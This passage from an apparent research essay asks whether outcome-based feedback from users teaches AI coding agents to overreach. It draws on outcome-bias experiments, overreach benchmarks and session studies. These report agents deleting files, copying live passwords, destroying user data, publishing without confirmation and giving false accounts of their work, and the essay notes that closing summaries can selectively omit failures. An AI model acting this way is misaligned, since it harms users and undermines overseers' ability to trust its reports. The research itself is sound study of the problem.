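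These defences fail when the user already has all the relevant information. If the log shows where the agent searched, and the user knows how often such files turn out to be in use, the broken billing is no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey count an effect of results as outcome bias only under such conditions. Psychologists have disputed this distinction. In a later article, Hershey and Baron argued that research on judging by results had failed to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that researchers could study how people judge by results without settling whether they are wrong to do so.

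Users may also sincerely approve of something they did not request. Real requests are short. In Cursor's benchmark, built from its own engineers' coding sessions, the median task description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. A developer cannot list every preference in 390 characters, and may discover some only after seeing the finished work. Jackson and colleagues argue that if a reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it is by definition better. On this view, an edit that a developer keeps may be better evidence of what they wanted than the request they typed.

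### When luck averages out

A careless deletion can turn out to do no harm, and the user's approval then rewards a bad decision. But training combines many judgments, so if such deletions often go wrong, the penalties for the failures can outweigh the rewards for the lucky successes.

Suppose again that a successful deletion is worth 1 to the user, a deletion that breaks the billing is worth −20, and a question is worth −0.2. If each deletion has a 90% chance of success, 100 deletions produce about 90 successes and 10 failures, for a total of 90 − 200 = −110. Asking 100 questions totals −20, so asking is better. If the chance of success is 99%, 100 deletions total 99 − 20 = 79, and deleting is better. If the reward for each result matches what it is worth to the user, the agent will learn to ask at 90% and delete at 99%, without anyone having to examine its reasoning.

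Luck takes longer to average out when failures are rare. If each deletion has a 90% chance of success, ten in a row will succeed about 35% of the time, but 100 in a row almost never will. A one-in-1,000 disaster, however, may not appear in the data for hundreds of sessions, and until it does, the reward doesn't reflect the risk. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even for Composer's everyday edits, and that they need large batches of data to make progress.

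Cursor's Tab feature, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, shows how well the averaging argument can work. Jackson and colleagues do not tell the model how likely a developer is to accept a suggestion, and assume it learns this from the rewards. Tab's mistakes also do little harm and are immediately visible.

An agent that deletes files may have none of these advantages. The averaging argument applies only if the reward reflects how much harm each failure does and includes the failures users would otherwise miss. The next table shows what happens to 100 deletions, each with a 90% chance of success, if either condition is not met.

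| How the reward counts failures | Total for 100 deletions | Total for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure costs 20, and users notice them all | −110 | −20 |
| Each failure costs 1, and users notice them all | +80 | −20 |
| Each noticed failure costs 20, but users notice only half | −5 | −20 |

The agent learns to ask, which is the better choice for the user, only in the top row. In the bottom row, five failures count as successes, enough to make deletion look better than asking. Collecting more ratings would not help, because averaging removes the effect of luck but not an error that makes every batch of ratings too favourable.

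Users may also underestimate harm to other people, such as customers who receive the wrong bill. Late failures may become a smaller problem as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But they have in mind tasks that run for a few hours, and a monthly billing job might not fail for weeks.

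The argument also assumes that users do not value being asked for its own sake. Suppose instead that users lose *v* whenever an agent makes a decision that belonged to them, even if the result is good. The threshold that would serve them best is then

*p* > (*b* − *u* + *v*)/(*a* + *b*).

With the numbers above and *v* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 94% to 97%. With *v* = 1.2 it reaches 100%, and no chance of success is high enough to justify acting without asking. A reward based only on results leaves *v* out. The training data reflects *v* only if users who notice an unrequested action rate it lower even when it works.

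### Approval after the fact is not permission

One objection to judging by results does not depend on how accurate the reward is. Emily's agent deleted promotional emails when she had asked only for suggestions. If she decides that she doesn't mind, she has accepted the result but has not given permission. Her approval also depends on which emails the agent deleted. When it acted, the agent could at most predict that she would approve.

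A defender of judging by results could reply that agents have to make such predictions all the time. A user's past reactions help show what their requests imply. If Emily tells the agent that it was right to delete the promotions and should keep doing so, similar deletions will then be within its scope. Approval after the fact can therefore inform later decisions, though it does not authorise the original one.

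But training on some users' approval changes how the agent treats every user. Suppose 95 users in 100 welcome a certain deletion and five object to it. If approval scores 1 and an objection scores −1, deleting without asking scores 0.9 on average, while asking first scores −0.2. The agent will learn to delete without asking any of the 100 users, although a question would have revealed which five objected, and the other 95 cannot give permission for them.

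This objection explains why overreach can be wrong even when users are pleased with it, but it does not show that feedback makes overreach more common. Someone who accepts the objection can still use results to teach an agent which risks are worth taking within its scope. A separate rule, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* already contains, can require the agent to ask before going further.

### Where the three views part

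All three views can use the same formula for the action threshold, but they require different values in it. They differ most directly on the penalty for asking a question. Feedback can teach caution if it barely penalizes an agent for needless questions. It can reward overreach only if it noticeably penalizes questions or penalizes failures far too little. Judging by results gives the right balance only if the penalties for questions and failures both match the burden each places on the user.

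Another question is whether people still judge by results when they know everything the decision-maker knew. If they don't, they were probably using results to make reasonable guesses about competence. If they do, such guesses can't fully explain their judgments, and training may reward luck, at least where there is too little data for luck to average out.

The effect of feedback also depends on how users react when they notice that an agent has exceeded its scope without doing any harm. If they don't mind, overreach that works will earn approval, and someone who defends judging by results can say the approval is deserved. If they object about as strongly as they do to a harmful case, feedback will discourage overreach whatever the result, as long as users notice it. Omission bias, the tendency to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, would discourage it further, but only if the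 people giving feedback show that bias, which the owners in DeScioli and colleagues' game did not.

The remaining disagreement is about what companies record, namely how many failures users notice before they rate the work and whether the reward reflects how much harm each failure did.

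## How people judge delegates who ignore instructions

Judging a decision by its result can be sensible when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people still do this when they know everything relevant, using experiments in which one person decides for another. The *principal* is the person who hands over a task, and the *delegate* is the person or system that carries it out. All the delegates in these experiments were human, and most could choose any option, so the experiments mainly show how people judge risky decisions. Only one experiment tested how people judge a delegate who ignores a request.

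### Judging by results with all the facts

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds and the result. In one, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation should relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their first rating.

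Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether the result should count when judging a decision, and seven said no. Four said they had ignored the result, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher on average.

In another of their experiments, 40 people rated choices between cash gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A fair roulette wheel decided each gamble, so the person choosing could not have known more than the judges did. People rated the decision to take the riskier option about 10 points higher when it won than when it lost. They also considered what the rejected option would have paid. When a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, they rated his decision 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

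Something similar could happen when an agent asks for permission. If the user replies that nothing needs the configuration file, they know deleting it would have been safe, and the question may seem less sensible than it was.

Supervisors also judge their staff by results. Baron and Hershey describe a study by Mitchell and Kalb, who asked nurses to assess other nurses' lapses, such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses' judgments of responsibility depended on whether the patient had fallen out of bed. Such a lapse is more like overreach than a sensible gamble is, because the nurse did something wrong whether or not the patient fell. But Baron and Hershey point out that a fall may reveal something the nurse should have known, such as that the patient was not alert. The study therefore doesn't separate outcome bias from reasonable guesses about what the nurse knew.

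### Lucky disobedience

In an experiment at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, people judged delegates by rewarding them at their own expense. In each round, a principal owned 100 points, each worth one euro cent, and a delegate decided how many to put into a risky investment. The investment had a one-in-three chance of returning 3.5 times the stake and otherwise lost all of it. The principal could then reward the delegate with up to 100 points from a separate fund that the investment did not affect. The same pair played five rounds, so principals had a reason to reward the decisions they wanted repeated.

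Of the 67 principals, 33 learned the result before choosing the reward. They gave an average of 28.78 points after a lucky result and 10.54 after an unlucky one. The other 34 chose the reward without knowing the result. They gave an average of 18.72 points when the investment went on to succeed and 18.94 when it went on to fail. All the principals knew the odds and the amount invested, so the result gave them no further information about the decision.

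The principals who knew the result also gave larger rewards for larger investments that succeeded, adding about 0.46 points for each extra point invested. After a failure, the amount invested made no significant difference to the reward. Since one investment in three succeeds, each extra point invested raised the expected reward by about 0.15 points, so a delegate who cared only about the reward should have invested everything. This was not necessarily bad for the principals, because the investment made a profit on average.

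Generosity might explain part of the gap, since a principal who has just won may want to share the winnings. A survey of 297 Americans avoided this possibility by using an imaginary investment and no rewards. Each person read that an adviser had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of their $10,000 into the same kind of risky investment. Only some learned the result. They rated the decision and the result separately, on seven-point scales from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", so they could say they liked the result but not the decision.

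Among people who did not know the result, the smaller investment scored 4.39 and the larger one 2.39. Success raised both ratings considerably, while failure lowered them by less. The drop for the smaller investment was not statistically significant. So people who would have disliked the larger investment were happier with it once they heard it had paid off.

Unlike the delegates in these two experiments, those in a third, with 324 participants in Heidelberg, had instructions they could ignore. Principals first stated what share of a person's money they thought each of five investment styles would put at risk, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth". They then chose a style, and a delegate invested up to €10 for them. Each principal saw the amount invested and the result, with a reminder of the request. The principal then sent the delegate one of four messages, saying they were very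 dissatisfied, dissatisfied, satisfied or very satisfied with the investment decision. The experiment produced 162 of these ratings.

The researchers counted a delegate as following the request if the amount invested fell within the range that the principal associated with the chosen style. On a scale where zero is neutral, delegates who ignored the request and got lucky scored 1.1 on average, significantly higher than the 0.6 for delegates who followed it and were unlucky. Delegates who ignored the request and were unlucky scored −0.2, which was not significantly different from neutral. Disobedience lowered the ratings significantly only when the investment failed.

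The hypothesis predicts this pattern for overreach. But disobedience in Heidelberg meant taking a different level of risk with money the delegate was authorised to invest, which could mean investing too little or too much. An agent that edits the right function more heavily than the user wanted is a closer parallel than one that deletes a file unrelated to the task. The principals also had to work out for themselves whether the delegate had followed the request, and they could attribute a mismatch to different ideas of what "balanced" or "growth" means. A user whose agent has plainly exceeded its scope has less reason to excuse it.

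These ratings also wouldn't necessarily teach a delegate to disobey. Suppose following the request and succeeding also scores 1.1. The investment had a one-in-three chance of success whatever the amount, so a delegate who followed the request would score about 0.77 on average, and one who ignored it about 0.23. Disobedience would earn better ratings only if it made success much more likely. For example, a delegate who was certain to fail by obeying would score higher on average by ignoring the request if that had more than a 62% chance of success. An agent that cannot finish its task within its scope faces a similar choice, although users may rate an unfinished task differently from a lost bet.

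### Punishing bad luck

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) let principals punish their delegates. A principal won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of their winning numbers. They started with one number, and the delegate could buy them up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal always saw how many the delegate had bought, and could then take up to $4 from the delegate, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken.

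When principals saw the roll before deciding, a win reduced the punishment by 67 cents, and each number the delegate had bought reduced it by 36 cents. Losing the roll raised the punishment about as much as buying two fewer numbers. Brownback and Kuhn put this at 1.4 standard deviations of effort, a standard deviation being how much the delegates' purchases typically varied. Among other principals, who had to decide before seeing the roll, each number bought reduced the punishment by 57 cents, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

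Judging delegates by luck can weaken their incentive to do well, as these figures illustrate. Each number costs the delegate 50 cents and raises the chance of winning by one-sixth. If the principal sees the roll, buying a number reduces the expected punishment by about 47 cents (36 cents plus a sixth of 67), which is less than the price. If the principal does not see the roll, the reduction is 57 cents, so the purchase is worthwhile. The estimates are imprecise, so the true reductions could both be above 50 cents or both below it.

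Punishment also changed how hard delegates tried in the next round. For each extra dollar of punishment, delegates who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more, while those who had done all they could by buying all four bought 0.19 fewer.

Brownback and Kuhn tested two remedies. One let principals choose not to see the roll until they had set the punishment. About 90% looked beforehand when looking was free, and 30% did even when it cost them 25 cents. The other gave the decision to 99 online judges who had no stake in the roll. These judges also punished bad luck as much as they punished a drop of 1.4 standard deviations in effort. Companies therefore can't assume that paid raters will ignore luck just because the raters have no stake in the project.

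Delegates understood the bias and used it. When they could decide whether the principal saw the roll, they revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses. When revealing a win cost them 25 cents, they still did so 64% of the time. Revealing a win reduced the punishment by 44 cents compared with hiding it. An AI agent has a similar opportunity in its closing message, where it can mention what worked and leave out what might not have.

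Luck may affect these judgments because people treat it as evidence of character. Brownback and Kuhn showed 100 other people single rounds of the game and asked them to guess how many numbers the delegate had bought on average over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the answer could earn them a dollar. People guessed 0.16 higher if the principal had won, even though they could see how many numbers the delegate had bought in that round. Some of Baron and Hershey's students explicitly reasoned this way. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

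Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini proposed a related explanation in 2013. According to Brownback and Kuhn, it is that people judge delegates as they would judge others in everyday life, who usually do have some influence over results. This habit misleads people when they can see the delegate's effort and chance decides the rest.

### Praise for luck or blame for misfortune

Outcome bias can encourage or discourage risk, depending on whether it increases the reward for success or the penalty for failure. In the file example, doubling the reward lowers the action threshold from 40% to 27%, while doubling the penalty raises it to 60%.

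Gurdal and colleagues emphasised blame, and many other studies have found that bad results affect people more than good ones. In the American survey, however, success changed the ratings more than failure did. In the Tilburg data, principals who knew the result gave 9.9 points more after a success and 8.3 points fewer after a failure than principals who did not, but the difference in size between these two effects was not significant. With failure twice as likely as success, a delegate could expect about 16.6 points a round from a principal who knew the result and 18.9 from one who did not.

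Praise and blame were more evenly matched in a card game that Baron and Hershey described to 111 students. Another student would choose twice between two decks, and each red card would win both of them $20. The students said how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to let the other student make two more choices. They answered before and after learning how the first two choices turned out. Of the 56 who read that both choices had won, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read that both had lost, 20 became less willing and five became more willing. The rest did not change their minds.

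In some versions of the game, luck increased trust in the student who had made the worse decision. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the second deck. The other student drew from the unknown deck first, then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but not after a red card. The students still became more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser. Users might similarly give an agent more freedom after a deletion that happened to do no harm.

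Brownback and Kuhn's experiment doesn't show whether praise or blame is stronger, because their principals could only punish. User feedback has the same problem if users have more reason to complain than to praise. In the Google study described earlier, developers sent about seven negative messages for every positive one. A company that trained on such messages would record more of the blame than the praise, even if users felt both equally.

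### Rewarding the worse choice

Judging by luck would do less damage if good decisions still earned more reward on average. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, shows that they need not. In an experiment in Toulouse, delegates chose between two lotteries on behalf of a principal. A virtual wheel of fortune had three equally likely results, which determined what each lottery paid. One pair of lotteries looked like this:

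| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | €19.98 | €10.76 | €1.54 |
| Worse lottery | €1.09 | €19.53 | €10.31 |

The better lottery's top, middle and bottom prizes are each 45 cents higher than the worse lottery's. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the better lottery, however they feel about risk. When principals later chose for themselves from several such pairs, they took the better one 94% of the time. But the worse lottery pays more on two spins out of three.

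After seeing which lottery the delegate had chosen and what both lotteries paid, the principal gave a €10 bonus either to that delegate or to another picked at random. The principal could not keep the money, so being generous to the delegate cost them nothing.

Loewenfeld's model of the principal's decision combines two comparisons: what the lotteries paid on this spin and what they were worth before it. Let λ (lambda) be the weight on the actual result, from 0 for a principal who ignores it to 1 for one who considers nothing else. If the principal values lotteries by their average prize, the delegate gets the bonus when

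λ × (prize received − prize missed) + (1 − λ) × (average prize of chosen lottery − average prize of other lottery) > 0.

Suppose the delegate chose the lottery worth €0.45 more on average, but the wheel landed on Result 2 and the principal received €8.77 less than the other lottery would have paid. If λ is 0, the total is 0.45 and the delegate gets the bonus. If λ is 0.2, the total is 0.2 × (−8.77) + 0.8 × 0.45, or about −1.39, and the delegate doesn't get the bonus.

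The total becomes negative once λ is above about 0.05, and the figures for Result 3 are the same. A principal who gives the result more than about 5% of the weight will therefore reward the better choice on one spin in three and the worse choice on the other two.

The 73 real principals who saw the spin were less consistent, but they also favoured the worse choice. They gave the bonus 61% of the time when the delegate had chosen the better lottery and 67% of the time when it had chosen the worse one, a small but statistically significant difference. Another 68 principals decided before the spin. Across four pairs of lotteries, they gave the bonus 86% of the time for the better choice and 34% of the time for the worse one.

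To check the explanation, Loewenfeld rearranged the prizes so that the better lottery paid more on two spins out of three, while each lottery kept its prizes and odds. The principals who saw the spin then gave delegates an incentive to choose the better lottery. A wish to share large winnings could not explain the change in incentives, because the rearrangement affected only what the lottery the delegate didn't choose would have paid on each spin.

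The size of the advantage also mattered. In another pair, where the better lottery's prizes were €5.23 higher, principals gave delegates a stronger incentive to choose it. In the model, only a principal with λ above 0.9 would favour the worse lottery there. Outcome bias is therefore most likely to make principals reward the wrong choice when the right one is only slightly better on average but usually looks worse afterwards.

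Loewenfeld gives the example of a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Most years have no flood, so voters who judge by results see the dike as a waste of money. An agent's question about a file can look just as wasteful if most such files turn out to be unused. The dike or the question could still be the right choice because it might prevent a rare but enormous loss. The principal's bonus, like a rater's choice between two responses, can't show how large that loss was.

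Most principals seem either to have relied almost entirely on the spin or to have ignored it. Loewenfeld estimates that between 66% and 80% relied on it entirely, depending on how the model treats inconsistent decisions. Principals who took longer to decide relied on the spin less, as did those who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. Users who rate an agent with a quick click may therefore be especially likely to judge by the result, although the experiment did not test whether slowing people down would make them rely on it less.

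Some experiments have found that people judge others mainly by their intentions. Brownback and Kuhn mention one by McCabe and colleagues in which only intentions mattered. Loewenfeld suggests one reason for such findings is that in many experiments on how people repay kindness, one option always pays the principal at least as much as the other. A good decision then never looks worse than the alternative, so outcome bias has little chance to appear.

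### Which delegates adapted

An incentive to choose badly does harm only if delegates respond to it, and most delegates in Loewenfeld's study did not. Loewenfeld asked the 73 delegates whose principals saw the spin to predict the bonus decisions. For the pair of lotteries in the table, a majority correctly expected the worse lottery to earn the bonus more often, but most of them still chose the better one.

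Some delegates may have felt obliged to choose well for the principal, but Loewenfeld doubts that this explains most of the choices. Many may not have thought about the bonus until somebody asked. They took about 15 seconds to make their first choice in each task and then 55 seconds to enter their predictions.

Delegates who did well on the cognitive reflection test tended to adapt more. Loewenfeld looked at the choices delegates made just after predicting the bonuses, in the two pairs of lotteries where many expected the worse choice to pay better. Among delegates who expected this, those with the lowest test score chose the better lottery in all three of their choices, while those with the highest score chose it in four of 14 (29%). These groups are small. Economics students were also more likely to act on their predictions.

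Most human delegates did not respond to the incentive in a single encounter. This is weak evidence that a trained AI agent would not respond either, because training can adapt an agent to its principals' rewards even if the agent never predicts those rewards.

Delegates who receive repeated feedback would be a better comparison. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a plan for such an experiment. Some delegates stay with the same principal and make 15 choices in each of four lottery tasks, learning after each choice whether they received the bonus. Loewenfeld expected outcome bias to persist, though perhaps in a weaker form, because these principals could influence what their delegates did next.

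The plan also tests whether principals would stand by their judgments, by showing them a summary of some of their bonus decisions and letting them change those decisions. They should correct the decisions that encourage the worse choice if they rewarded luck by mistake, but not if they did so deliberately. The registry entry, Loewenfeld's *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (2025), gives a target of 880 participants and lists the trial as completed, but it links to no data or paper. No results appear to be public, so it remains unknown whether repeated feedback taught the delegates to choose the worse lottery.

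### From human delegates to AI agents

People may also care who makes a decision, apart from how it turns out. In a laboratory experiment in Zurich, principals often kept the right to decide even when delegating it would have earned them more. This suggests that giving up a decision can be a loss in itself, like the *v* in the earlier formula for the action threshold. But someone reluctant to give up a decision may not object afterwards if somebody else takes it and succeeds. In Heidelberg, principals did not rate successful delegates significantly lower for ignoring their request.

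No published experiment appears to have varied both whether an AI agent had permission to act and how its action turned out. People might judge agents differently from human delegates. If luck matters because people take the outcome as a sign of character, it may matter less when they think of the agent as a tool. Or it may matter more, because a user can expect the same model to behave the same way on the next task.

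The delegates in these experiments also could not stop and ask. Their principals' judgments support the claim that people judge by results, but they don't show how much a question would have annoyed anyone. The losses were small too, at most €10 for the Heidelberg principals, who felt roughly neutral about a delegate who ignored their request and failed. A user who has lost a month's billing is unlikely to be so forgiving.

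## How often AI agents overreach, and when users object

Evidence about AI agents comes mainly from benchmarks and records of real coding sessions. The benchmarks measure how often agents exceed their scope, and so how much overreach there is for feedback to reward or punish. The session records show what developers complain about, which helps test the hypothesis's first two claims, that users judge overreach by its result and that they steadily penalise underreach.

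### Test tasks with a boundary to cross

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Gen, a benchmark of 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder or repairing a test. Each request comes with files that could lead the agent to do more than the user asked. The agents ran with permission prompts switched off, so nobody could stop an action before it happened.

The benchmark uses fixed rules to decide whether an agent has overreached. One program records every command the agent types into the operating system. A second record covers the agent's built-in tools, such as its file editor, which the first program cannot capture. The benchmark also compares the files before and after the run. If any forbidden action appears, the run counts as overeager, whether or not the agent finished the task. To check that each scenario could separate careful agents from reckless ones, Qu and colleagues first tested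 it with scripted behaviour. They kept it only if a cautious script could finish the job without breaking a rule and a reckless script broke at least one.

The average rate of overreach was 10.8% in about 7,500 trials with four products: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source agent. That rate is probably a little too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the rules for detecting overreach had caught every real case, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most frequently flagged.

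Agents overreached much less when the request said what they were allowed to do. In 76 of the scenarios, Qu and colleagues compared the same request with and without a section headed "Scope of consent". Claude Code, running the Chinese model GLM-4.6, never overreached with the section and did so in 13 scenarios (17.1%) without it. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the section and 15.8% without it.

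The size of this effect is uncertain. When the researchers also randomly varied the wording, the number of files and other features, removing the section raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. But the effect was in the same direction for every model they tested, so agents sometimes overreach because they guess wrongly about limits they would respect if they knew them. Real users seldom state these limits. An agent that had learned to treat silence as permission would show the same pattern, so the result does not explain why the agents guess as they do.

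### The same model in different software

*SNARE*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found more overreach, flagging 19.5% of 10,000 trials with the same four products and five models. In one task, the user asked only for a database to be moved to a new format. All four products opened a file of live passwords and copied the passwords into the finished work, when they could have referred to them by name.

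SNARE deliberately searches for situations in which agents overreach. After each round of trials, it runs more of the scenarios that have most often led the agent being tested to overreach. It also adds pressure, such as an urgent deadline or a tempting old backup file. Qu and colleagues therefore describe 19.5% as the rate at which they could provoke overreach and warn against reading it as the rate in normal use.

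Some of the flagged runs may not be overreach. One of the added phrases, "Feel free to clean up anything else", widens the agent's scope. SNARE also flags any unexpected new or missing file, even one the user would have accepted as part of the job.

The next table compares the two benchmarks. The OverEager-Gen column gives the range across the three models that researchers tested in every product.

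| Product | OverEager-Gen | SNARE (average of five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 36.2% |

In SNARE, the choice of product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in overreach, the choice of model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. The product is the software around the model, which supplies its tools and standing instructions and controls when it must stop. In OverEager-Gen, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code, although its training was the same in both.

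This makes it hard to attribute a product's behavior to user feedback. A high rate of overreach might come from the product's instructions or from how readily it lets the model continue. Changing the software might reduce the rate without retraining the model.

But the 56% depends heavily on OpenHands, which had the lowest rates in one benchmark and the highest in the other. Qu and colleagues suggest that SNARE's rule about new and missing files and its search for troublesome scenarios explain much of the increase. The other three products average between 11% and 16% in SNARE, while the five models average between about 6% and 20% across those three products. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate of any model in all four products. So models seem to differ in how readily they overreach, and training is a likely reason. Neither benchmark can show which part of training is responsible,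 because neither compares models that differ only in the feedback they received.

The best estimate of how often agents overreach in everyday work comes from Meta. Nanda and colleagues used a language model to search about 43,000 of the company's coding sessions for several kinds of fault, whether or not the developer had complained. They found unrequested changes in 6.6% of the sessions. This figure probably excludes some overreach, because their separate category for ignored instructions includes excessive editing.

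### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied complaints in 20,574 real coding sessions. The researchers used a language model to find *pushback* (a user's visible correction, rejection, failure report or interruption) and describe what had gone wrong. A second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

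Overreach appeared in 10.2% of the episodes, or about 1,640. Sometimes a developer asked a question and the agent treated it as permission to change the code. Other times, the developer gave the agent a narrow task and it also added infrastructure or redesigned part of the program. Overreach was less common than breaking a rule the developer had stated (38%, the largest category), misreading requests (27%), false reports about the agent's own work (23%) and faulty code (18%).

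That largest category also contains overreach, including some of the worst cases. One developer wanted help setting up passwordless logins. The agent changed the cloud configuration and destroyed existing users' data, then proposed a change that would have destroyed data again, and the developer swore at it repeatedly. Tang and colleagues classify this as breaking a constraint. An agent that does what the user has forbidden has also exceeded its scope, so the 10.2% figure understates how often developers object to overreach.

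Developers took over the work themselves more often after overreach than after any other fault, in 13.3% of overreach cases compared with 5.5% of all cases. These percentages appear to cover only the episodes whose ending is visible in the conversation, about one in 11. If that proportion also holds for overreach, the 13.3% represents about 20 cases. Developers may also take over without being angry. Tang and colleagues suggest that pressing an undo button is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse.

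In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. Eleven episodes is about one for every 1,900 sessions, which fits the premise that serious failures are rare, though the count leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the conversation.

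### Do they object when no harm is done?

The hypothesis predicts that users rarely object to overreach that does no harm. Tang and colleagues do not report severity for overreach alone, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Agents damaged the project or another system in 1,372 episodes. About 720 of these involved faulty code, which leaves about 650. Even if every one of the 650 was a case of overreach, about 990 of the 1,640 overreach complaints, or 60%, would concern cases with no recorded damage. (This assumes that few episodes involved both overreach and faulty code. If many did, the true share could be lower.)

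So developers do seem to object to overreach that breaks nothing, but a harmless action can still have a result the user dislikes. In one of the study's examples, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slide's proportions, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be in widescreen landscape. The agent had exceeded its scope, but the developer corrected the result without mentioning permission. In 39% of the overreach episodes, the agent had also misunderstood what the developer wanted. Complaints in such cases are consistent with developers judging the agent by its results.

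The severity labels are also a poor guide to whether a result was good. An unwanted edit can be labelled as damage simply because the agent applied it, as the slide change was. When the language model assigned severity, it agreed with the experts' final label in only 64% of a test sample.

Even a full breakdown of complaints by severity would not show how often users let overreach pass, because it would cover only the cases that drew complaints. Suppose that agents overreach 1,000 times without doing harm and 100 times with a harmful result, and that users object to 10% of the harmless cases and 90% of the harmful ones. That makes 100 complaints about harmless overreach and 90 about harmful overreach. More than half of the complaints concern harmless cases, even though users let 90% of those cases pass. An agent trained on these reactions would still learn that users usually don't object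 to overreach that does no harm.

Objections made before there is any result would be the most direct evidence that users don't judge an agent's initiative by its results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from its collection of real coding sessions. A developer asked the agent to update a project's introductory document, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

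Users of these agents also tend to interrupt when an agent is about to act on its plan. The command for leaving planning mode made up only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users who interrupt at this point are judging what the agent intends to do, although they may simply think the plan is bad. They can also interrupt only if they are watching the agent.

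### Overreach that nobody mentions

Tang and colleagues excluded unrequested actions that drew no visible objection. This is sensible for a study of breakdowns, since a developer who says nothing may be happy with the action. But it removes the cases that matter most to the hypothesis, those in which overreach succeeded or seemed to.

In the first pass, the language model flagged many actions as inappropriate even though the developer had not complained. The second pass removed about 13,800 records of all kinds. About 2,060 of these described an unrequested action with no sign that the developer was dissatisfied, which is more than the 1,640 overreach complaints that remained in the study.

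Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that developers objected to about 44% of the overreach the language model found. The true share could easily be lower, because the model was told to ignore actions that drew no pushback and may have left out others besides the 2,060 it recorded anyway. It could also be higher, because some of those 2,060 actions may have been within the scope of the request. Nobody has checked how many of the 2,060 turned out well.

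A developer who says nothing about an agent's action may welcome it, fail to notice it, or consider it too minor to mention. They may also undo it by hand. Baumann and colleagues traced agents' code line by line and found that 59.4% of it survived into the version the developer saved. Developers had deleted 29.8%, and they may never have mentioned many of these deletions to the agent. A company that trains on what users write would miss these unmentioned rejections, while one that trains on which edits survive would record them.

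Developers may keep code without examining it. In sessions where agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code, developers kept 65.0% of what the agents produced, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the code could be better or the checking less careful. An automatic security scan suggests that less careful checking is at least part of the explanation. Code saved from the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, more than three times as many as code from the shared sessions. Most of this code was presumably requested, but the same inattention would let overreach pass, and failures that users don't notice lower the action threshold.

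A session enters SWE-chat only when the developer saves work to the project, so the dataset may also leave out sessions that a developer gave up on entirely. Some of those probably ended because the agent did too much, and others because it kept asking questions or refused to continue.

### Complaints about too much caution

The hypothesis's second claim is that users complain mildly nearly every time an agent underreaches. The session records contain little evidence for this, partly because researchers have hardly looked for it.

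Tang and colleagues have no category for underreach. Some developers had to tell an agent repeatedly to stop asking for confirmation, and Tang and colleagues classify these cases as broken constraints, along with the destroyed user data. The category also includes agents that refused to use an available model or wrongly said they could not take a screenshot. Nobody has counted how many of the complaints in this category concern too much caution and how many too little.

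A needless question counts as a broken constraint in the study only if the developer has already told the agent not to ask. A developer who answers "yes, obviously" to a first question hasn't stated a rule, and the study has no obvious category for the complaint. The language model sometimes faulted an agent's manner, for example for not asking first or for being wordy, without any sign that the developer minded. The second pass removed about 590 of these records.

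Nanda and colleagues reviewed hundreds of disliked sessions at Meta and grouped the faults into similar categories: departures from the request, reasoning problems such as endless loops, and failed tool calls. None of the categories covers needless questions. Since the researchers concentrated on the most common faults, such questions were probably not a leading cause of dislikes. But the researchers don't report how many dislikes fell into each category, so we can't tell from their study whether users punish overreach more or less than other faults.

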